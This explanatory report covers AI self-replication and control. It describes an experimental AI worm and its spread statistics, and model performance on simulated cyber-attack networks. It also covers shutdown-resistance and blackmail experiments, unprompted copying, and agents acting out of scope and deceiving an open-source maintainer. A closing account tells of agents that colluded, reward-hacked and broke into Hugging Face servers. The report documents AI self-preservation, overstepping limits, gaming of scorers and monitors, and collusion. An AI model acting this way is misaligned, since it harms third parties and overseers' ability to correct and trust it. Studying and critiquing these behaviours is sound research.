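In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and let it spread on a closed network (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, and repairing the flaws those attacks rely on stops the worm. This one used an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single GPU, to work out a separate attack for each machine it encountered.

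The network consisted of 33 virtual machines imitating a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, Guan and colleagues started the worm on one additional machine and left it alone for seven days. On average, it gained administrative control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8 per cent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

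Only 44 per cent of the worm's individual attacks succeeded. The others usually failed because the model chose a sensible approach but made mistakes in the code. The worm made up for this by trying again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 69 per cent of the time, close to the 70 per cent of machines that the worm eventually controlled. A modest success rate per attempt is therefore weak evidence that a machine is safe when an attacker can freely try again.

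Copies in this experiment were less complete than in Palisade's. Most of the machines had no GPU, so the worm copied only its software onto them, and that software sent queries to a model running elsewhere. Even for the five machines designated as having GPUs, the main experiment used a shared pool of chips and did not require the worm to install its own model. In a separate test, the worm installed the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues had also written special tools for copying, because the model kept making errors without them. With those tools, 88 per cent of successful break-ins led to a copy.

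Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran software to detect or block an attack. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Older worms spread far faster. A security team would have days to notice this one, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no way to hide. They warn that the delay will shrink as models become faster and cheaper.

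Fixing known flaws would also protect less completely against this worm than against an ordinary one. Three extra machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given the published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It could therefore exploit any newly published flaw within days, without anyone rewriting its code.

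The worm sometimes changed its own code after a failed attempt. Guan and colleagues had to confine it with controls outside the machines it could reach. They also checked each infection directly because the worm could have altered its own logs.

### A network with real security controls

Palisade and the Toronto group studied copying on weak targets, while AISI has tested attacks on harder targets without the copying. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulation so far.

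Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike the earlier simulation, it contained no deliberately planted attack route. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without advice on how to do it.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's simulated network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6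 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the fastest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. The people best placed to make that forecast were badly wrong, which is a reason to distrust reassurances that depend on a target being too hard for current models.

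The result still falls well short of a break-in at a guarded company. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The network ran automatic protective software, but no security team monitored it and nothing responded to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. Zero Energy also lacked the cloud services that most real companies rely on.

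A configuration error also let the agents reach internal systems without first having to break into the network, although they had no login details. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about what a model can do once inside a network than about how it gets in. AISI plans to test starting from inside and starting from outside separately.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Both remarks are right, but a small manufacturer with old servers and no security analysts should pay more attention to the warning about real networks, while a bank with analysts on duty overnight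 can take some comfort from the limits on what the results prove.

### Where a copy could live

The Astra models did not have to move their own weights. A model that OpenAI runs on its own servers stops when OpenAI switches it off, even if it has entered many other networks. To become independent, it would first have to steal its weights from the company and then find hardware able to run them. Open-weight models would not need to steal their weights, but their size is still a problem. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B fill about 119 gigabytes, and the model needed two top-end GPUs. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers open to the internet have suitable GPUs, though they expect the number to grow as models shrink.

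In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested the cheapest hardware they could find and reported that a model with nine billion weights got another model working on 8 of 9 types. In simplified tests, the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 carried out the whole replication process. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 had to spread a model with eight billion weights across eight machines on an isolated network. It took over all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. As with Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen, the model doing the work was stronger than the one it installed. The Straits Times reported in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* that the researchers had also removed some of the security steps.

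Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion weights to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Such models can now do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and so has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones, though anyone can download the models concerned and try to repeat the work.

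In the same study, Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing $55 each. It produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy, which would take the boxes about six years at that speed. This estimate is somewhat too high, because models read text faster than they write it. But even two million boxes, about the number of devices in Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre GPUs.

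Even slow copying can produce a large population. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of this kind to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days and never ran short of devices, one copy would become about a million in two months. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* nevertheless treats the study as evidence that such systems are not about to spread widely.

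An agent could also rent computers instead of stealing them. It wouldn't have to search for weak machines with GPUs, but it would need money and would sometimes have to prove its identity. In 2024 METR described a broader threat it called "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR treated this as separate from a person releasing a worm on purpose. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments Albeu relays from TechCrunch, thinks unauthorised copying may be likelier inside systems already set up to run powerful models. An AI company's own servers, for example, already have the chips, the software and perhaps the weights, so most of the five steps are done before the agent starts.

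### What defenders could change

Defences affect both numbers in the formula for R. Repairing flaws and removing old machines lowers the success rate, and dividing a network into sealed parts lowers the number of targets within reach. Faster detection gives a copy less time to try them. Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour and defenders remove it after five hours. At a success rate of 6 per cent, it leaves an average of 0.3 successors and the population dies out, but at 33 per cent it leaves 1.65 and the population grows. A response time that works against one generation of models can therefore fail against the next.

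Copying a large model is conspicuous because it involves moving tens or hundreds of gigabytes and then running GPUs hard on a machine that may never have been used that way. Air and colleagues point out that this would stand out less at a company that handles large models every day, and such companies are also the ones with the right hardware.

Once copies are running on many people's machines, there is no single place from which to shut them all down. In the Toronto design, the surviving copies could take over the work of those that defenders removed, and could reinfect a cleaned machine. Defenders would have to find the copies and repair the flaws that let them in faster than the remaining copies could spread. Blocking public downloads of the model's weights would help only a little. In some of Palisade's runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, but in most it copied them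 directly from the machine it was already on.

None of these experiments combined a hardened network, a live security team and the copying of weights. AISI's result makes breaking in look like less of a barrier than it did in May, at least for the strongest closed models. The models that can copy themselves freely are weaker and have only done it against easy targets.

### Why two companies dropped the threshold

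Anthropic and OpenAI give self-replication less weight in their safety rules than they used to. Anthropic's policy at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. In 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so it no longer holds up the release of a model. Air and colleagues record these changes but not the companies' reasons.

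The best argument for the change is that copying does little harm by itself. Pan and colleagues' agent copied itself onto a machine the researchers had provided, without harming anyone. The danger comes from what the copies can do and whether anyone can remove them, so a company might reasonably tie its safeguards to hacking ability or automated research instead. A second argument is that holding back a closed model does nothing about open-weight models that can already copy themselves. This argument is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2024, when Anthropic first weakened the rule and the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Palisade had not yet appeared.

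A weakness of the argument from harm is that hacking ability determines only how much damage an agent can do before somebody switches it off, and an agent that can replicate itself may keep running elsewhere after that. A company that tests only for hacking ability could therefore approve a moderately skilled model whose copies nobody could recall. The threshold was also weakened while AISI's measure of self-replication ability was rising from 5 to 60 per cent, which is when such a rule would have begun to restrict the companies.

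## Controlled tests of whether systems try to take control

To test whether an agent is inclined to take control, rather than whether it can, researchers give it an ordinary task and leave it some way to gain access or avoid being stopped. They don't tell it to use that opening, and they count how often it does. The researchers design both the task and the opening, so they may prompt the behaviour they are looking for, and most of the dispute over these tests is about whether they did.

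### A shutdown notice in a maths test

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through the series, it received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

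Those agents had a task and no instruction to accept shutdown, so carrying on was a fair guess at what the user wanted. More surprisingly, some still resisted after the prompt told them to comply. With that instruction, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the prompt added that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt put shutdown above everything else.

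A team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the test to find out why models resist. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs under each set of conditions:

| What the researchers told Gemini | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and Gemini must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before every other instruction, and this is how to do it | 100% |
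| The same, but a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the notice comes after Gemini has handed in its answers | 100% |

DeepMind's measure was stricter than Palisade's because it counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The 93 per cent failure rate without any warning therefore includes runs in which Gemini only tried to save its work or submit its answers early. With the clearest instructions, neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

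If Gemini valued its own survival, being told it would be wiped should have made it resist more, and finishing the maths should not have made it stop resisting. DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though it does not rule out a mild preference for staying on. I would be slightly more cautious, because no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a company that shut down 100,000 agents a day could see up to 300 of them resist. Palisade's clearer prompts also did not remove the resistance completely, and they worked less well than DeepMind's when DeepMind tried them. A one-week replication on the blog of BlueDot, an AI safety course provider, leaves open whether resistance would return under greater pressure if the instructions stayed clear.

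DeepMind's post led to a disagreement about what it had explained away. One reader argued that an agent which avoids shutdown so it can finish its maths is doing exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. The reader added that the effect of the clear instruction only shows that today's models give more weight to instructions than to that reasoning, and that nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the test is no longer evidence for the general tendency. Both can be right, since the chess robot had no general tendency to preserve itself either, and its owner would still have had trouble unplugging it. But if a sentence in the prompt reliably stops the resistance, the owner has a remedy that would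 not work on a robot with a lasting tendency to keep itself running.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations and probably will continue to. He denies that the test is much evidence about catastrophe, because it covered one task in which resistance did no harm, and because Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after models were told to comply. His objection is a reasonable limit on what the test supports. It also sets a standard that no safe experiment could fully meet, since researchers cannot let a system cause a catastrophe to see whether it would stop when asked.

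### Blackmail at a fictional company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of research with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of real language, but they did not work out how often she would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

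Summerfield and colleagues, who all worked at AISI, think the blackmail story prompted the model in a similar way. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The test therefore shows that the model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in an office where it had other options, such as a complaints procedure. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells the audience little about how he behaves at home.

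Anthropic also ran a version in which it gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would have the same priorities, so blackmail would not protect any assigned task. Most models still used blackmail. In their reasoning, some described self-preservation as critical, while others expressed doubt about the claim that the replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

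This is the best evidence from these older tests that something beyond the task was at work, but it does not answer the objection about role-play. The emails still contained a threat, a secret and a deadline, so the model may have resorted to blackmail because that is what usually happens next in such stories. Researchers could test this by keeping the affair and the deadline but having the supervisor cancel something that doesn't affect the model, such as a catering contract. If the model blackmailed the supervisor just as often, the story would be producing the behaviour. If it did so only when its own replacement was at stake, self-preservation would be a much better explanation.

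Summerfield and colleagues similarly suggest that conflicting instructions could explain the behaviour. They imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two, yet researchers describe the same wavering between "finish the problems" and "shut down" as an attempt to avoid shutdown. DeepMind's version of the test, with the notice after the maths, is close to the control they wanted, and its results supported their suggestion.

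They also answer some likely objections to their critique. To the objection that a single alarming example is enough when the possible harm is so large, they reply that an unrepeated example might be chance, as when a tennis player wrongly calls one serve out. They concede that waiting for perfect controls has a drawback in AI research that it did not have in chimpanzee research, because AI systems are getting cleverer every few months and chimpanzees were not. Their least convincing answer is that systems that can scheme but have no inclination to are a lesser danger because people can tell a compliant system what to do, which is reassuring only if the people giving the orders mean well.

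### Copies that nobody ordered

At Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. The agent ran as a service on a cluster of computers and could launch more copies of it. In one setting, requests piled up and the agent had to get its workload back to a healthy level. In the other, as in the later test by Liu and colleagues, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service. The researchers tested 21 models ten times each in both settings and reported that more than half showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

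Adding copies is a normal response to both problems, so the useful figure is what Zhang and colleagues call overuse, the share of trials in which an agent launched more copies than the task required:

| Model | Overuse when requests piled up | Overuse when copies were disappearing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
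| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 0% |

The two models that went too far every time in one setting never did so in the other, and the Claude models showed the opposite pattern. Anyone who tested only one setting would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which models to worry about.

Air and colleagues summarise the study as finding that over half the models attempt self-replication under operational pressure, which makes the behaviour sound more like an escape than it was. In the July 2025 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues at the same laboratory treat the decision to launch copies as the agent's own intent, because the instructions never mention replication. But an agent told to keep a service available has a reason to launch copies when something keeps deleting it, even if the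 instructions don't mention copying. Spare copies are also a sensible precaution, so it is hard to say how many are too many. Zhang and colleagues even scored moving the service beyond the reach of the removal process as completing the task.

Another experiment with four of the models separates pursuing the task from seeking survival slightly better. The researchers repeated the busy-service setting but forbade the agent from consuming or interfering with the cluster's resources. They then added a warning that they would shut the agent down and replace it if it failed.

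| Model | Trials with copying, no ban | With the ban | With the ban and the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The results for o4-mini are far too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a threat to survival can make a model disregard a restriction. The difference was one extra trial in ten, though o4-mini also went from no overuse to overuse in two trials. Across all four models, the threat made almost no difference. The results under the ban are more worrying, because Zhang and colleagues' own figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial despite the ban, although they write that the Claude models stopped replicating completely. It never launched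 more copies than the task needed, so it seems to have put the task ahead of the rule rather than tried to spread.

### Going out of bounds in security tests

More recent models also put the task ahead of the rules, and do so more skilfully. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat in at least some of its cybersecurity evaluations. Cheating here means taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

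A few days later, agents in one of AISI's own tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. OpenAI (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, in 10 of the runs.

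| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

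Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. This test avoids one weakness of the blackmail test, because nobody wrote a story in which deception was the only way forward. But in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although in others it misbehaved even with everything it needed. The prompt also named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agent could use the internet or tell it to leave real people alone.

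The rate for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent) also needs caution, because the runs were not independent trials. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and what it left behind influenced later runs. The result is a striking anecdote, and Summerfield and colleagues at AISI had warned their field a year earlier about relying on anecdotes. AISI therefore says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

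AISI found similar behaviour in tests of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra acted outside the test's scope in a minority of cases, even after AISI had spelled out that scope. These included simulated supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that the target will later install.

Astra did much better in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its assigned scope. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the software company noze, reports that the rate of doing so was 48.2 per cent for Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0 per cent for Astra. OpenAI also says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions or get round controls in realistic workplace tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra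 Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the less flattering outside results out of its launch announcement, though they appear in the technical document published with the model.

Both findings may be accurate. OpenAI's test resembles an incident that the company had good reason to train its next model not to repeat. As with the Qwen and Claude models in Shanghai, good behaviour in one situation did not carry over to another. A buyer who saw only the 0.0 per cent result would have learned only that OpenAI had dealt with one kind of overreach.

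AISI had earlier reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, and the main behaviours it describes from July don't include any either. The agents created accounts, wrote to strangers and left material for each other, all of which could help them find the hidden data. Copying their own weights to someone else's server would not have helped. AISI says the agents did these things to complete the task. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which fits a system that does what it was asked to do but with consequences nobody agreed to.

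### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. DeepMind's shutdown experiment found signs of the worse behaviour. When the researchers had warned Gemini to comply with any shutdown notice, it failed to comply at once in 16 per cent of runs. In 89 per cent of those failures, Gemini questioned in its written reasoning whether the notice was part of the puzzle. In fewer than 2 per cent of all runs, it neither complied at once nor voiced this suspicion.

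This explanation relies on the model's written reasoning, which another copy of Gemini classified and people checked only in part. Summerfield and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's answer. They also object to saying that a model "knows" it is being tested just because it can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. A program can learn to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is.

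AISI is uncertain how far the model in its July runs recognised that it was acting against real people, according to its technical report, as quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive someone. But the maintainer was no safer, because an agent that mistakes the real world for a game can do as much damage as one that doesn't. Developers who train agents on thousands of simulated tasks give them plenty of reason to make this mistake.

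A system that behaves better just to pass a test is harder to detect, because the result looks like success. Futurum Group reports that Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol, which gives monitors less to examine. It also reports that in adversarial tests Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors built to detect this. Astra's 0.0 per cent result in OpenAI's test would be more convincing if researchers could show that it had not recognised the test's purpose.

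### Overreach for a task, or an aim to hold power

An agent that overreaches to complete a task seeks access only while it helps with that task, whereas an agent with a standing aim to hold power would seek access whatever the task and try to keep it afterwards. The two can look identical during the task, so the informative tests are those in which the task no longer gives the agent a reason to seek or keep access.

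| Situation | Overreach for the task predicts | A standing aim predicts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished when the shutdown notice arrives | The agent complies | The agent resists | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always complied |
| A replacement with the same priorities will take over | The agent has no reason to resist | The agent resists | Most models in Anthropic's test used blackmail |
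| A threat of shutdown accompanies an unchanged task and ban | Little change, since the agent was already trying to finish | More copying | Almost no change in four models |
| Extra access is useless for the task and costs the agent part of its score | The agent leaves it alone | The agent takes it | None of these studies tried this |

Most of the evidence suggests that systems overreach to complete a task, though Anthropic's result is the main exception. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang points to another possible exception. In recent findings, models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. A model that inflates another model's score to save it is protecting neither its own task nor itself. It may be acting out a story about loyalty, and the caterer comparison could test that explanation equally well.

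An agent that overreaches only to finish a task can still do harm. If nearly every long task gives an agent some use for more access, millions of agents seeking temporary access could cause much of the trouble that people fear from one agent seeking permanent access. But the two problems need different remedies. Clear limits, tasks with a defined end and credentials that expire should work on an agent that seeks access only for its current task. They would only delay an agent with a goal that persists across tasks, because it would have a reason to look for ways around them between tasks.

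A test could distinguish a model that seeks control from one that only overreaches to complete a task. Researchers would give the same model many unrelated tasks in settings it has no reason to think are artificial. In each, it could gain access that could not help with the task, but only by giving something up. After the work was done, the researchers would ask for the access back. If the model took such access and tried to keep it in most of the tasks, with nothing in the scenarios hinting that it should, overreach for a task could not explain its behaviour. If it returned all the access, the result would be less conclusive, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would do the same.

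## What happened when agents reached real computers

Real incidents avoid the main weakness of controlled tests because no researcher set them up to draw out bad behaviour. Their own weakness is that most of the evidence belongs to the company responsible. The best documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two long accounts of it were published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on a study of the agents' messages and reasoning, carried out on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

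### Two months of warnings

The trouble began when agents were given tasks they could not complete. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files stored online, but it had no internet access. It looked for a way to get online and tried unsuccessfully to do so through an internal store from which agents installed software. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents were using the store as a message board and had used what they learned there to get onto the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this at the time.

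On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a security test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California's later complaint against OpenAI says the company took the activity for part of a test of abilities.

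On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked the store offline. Responders discovered the takeover, replaced the store and blocked the flaw behind it, and OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July. The company says its incident leaders did not yet appreciate the significance of agents writing to each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They also weaken the idea that people will switch a system off once it misbehaves, since people started these agents again after seeing the misbehaviour and repairing the damage.

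### From a request for help to 41 servers

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it, each supposedly alone in its own sandbox, and switched off its filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95 per cent of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

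The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages in the software store and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over 1,000 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget of computing time sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work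 traceable to it. The agents also developed rules for who could change shared files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, through a flaw in the store that its maker had not known about. Two days later, one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed. On 11 July, agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose data and then to run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator control in several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 of the company's working servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part.

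Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

At about 1.30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own tests until 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

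OpenAI made the connection because of a second intrusion, into its own systems. On 19 July, agents in other test runs gained administrator control of part of its research computing. One group, running on a different internal model, used keys that earlier agents had left in storage. An alert about unusual account activity set off the investigation. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected cluster. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. The leftover keys gave the earlier agents a lasting presence of a sort, since they let a different model regain control a week later, after the earlier agents' runs had ended.

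### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues studied the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. AI systems read each agent's written reasoning and tagged every aim they found, so most agents received more than one tag.

| Aim in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
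| Shared computers or login details in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records of other attempts. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task without breaking the program. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the text. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find material showing how this check worked, so that they could get past it. OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have handed in the text and received full marks.

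OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues say the two aims were often hard to separate. On either account, the agents were trying to pass without doing the work, which is reward hacking. Neither account suggests that they set out to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

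In a sample of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was not an intended part of the test, and found none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was allowed. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but carried on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. A few agents held back. One refused to join, and one avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Another vetoed an agent's plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and that agent dropped the plan. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions and worked around automated security checks, mostly to fool the scorer or get past an immediate obstacle rather than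 to hide from people.

Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The attack therefore met little resistance among agents that had found it, but this figure is not the rate at which such agents break rules in general. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them, and if there were at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent ever used the board.

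Reward hacking does not explain everything in the transcripts. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the result would help others cheat. One of them still had a large budget left and worried about wasting it, but after some pressure from other agents it decided the sacrifice was "rational". It reasoned partly that it had little chance of a good score anyway, so it was giving up less than it might seem.

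The agents probably learned this behavior in training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it found that in rare cases agents in training had also learned to use improvised channels and been rewarded for the results. Like the agent that learned to collect keys and then ignored the chests, these agents carried a habit that had been useful in training, cooperation, into a test where each was supposed to work alone.

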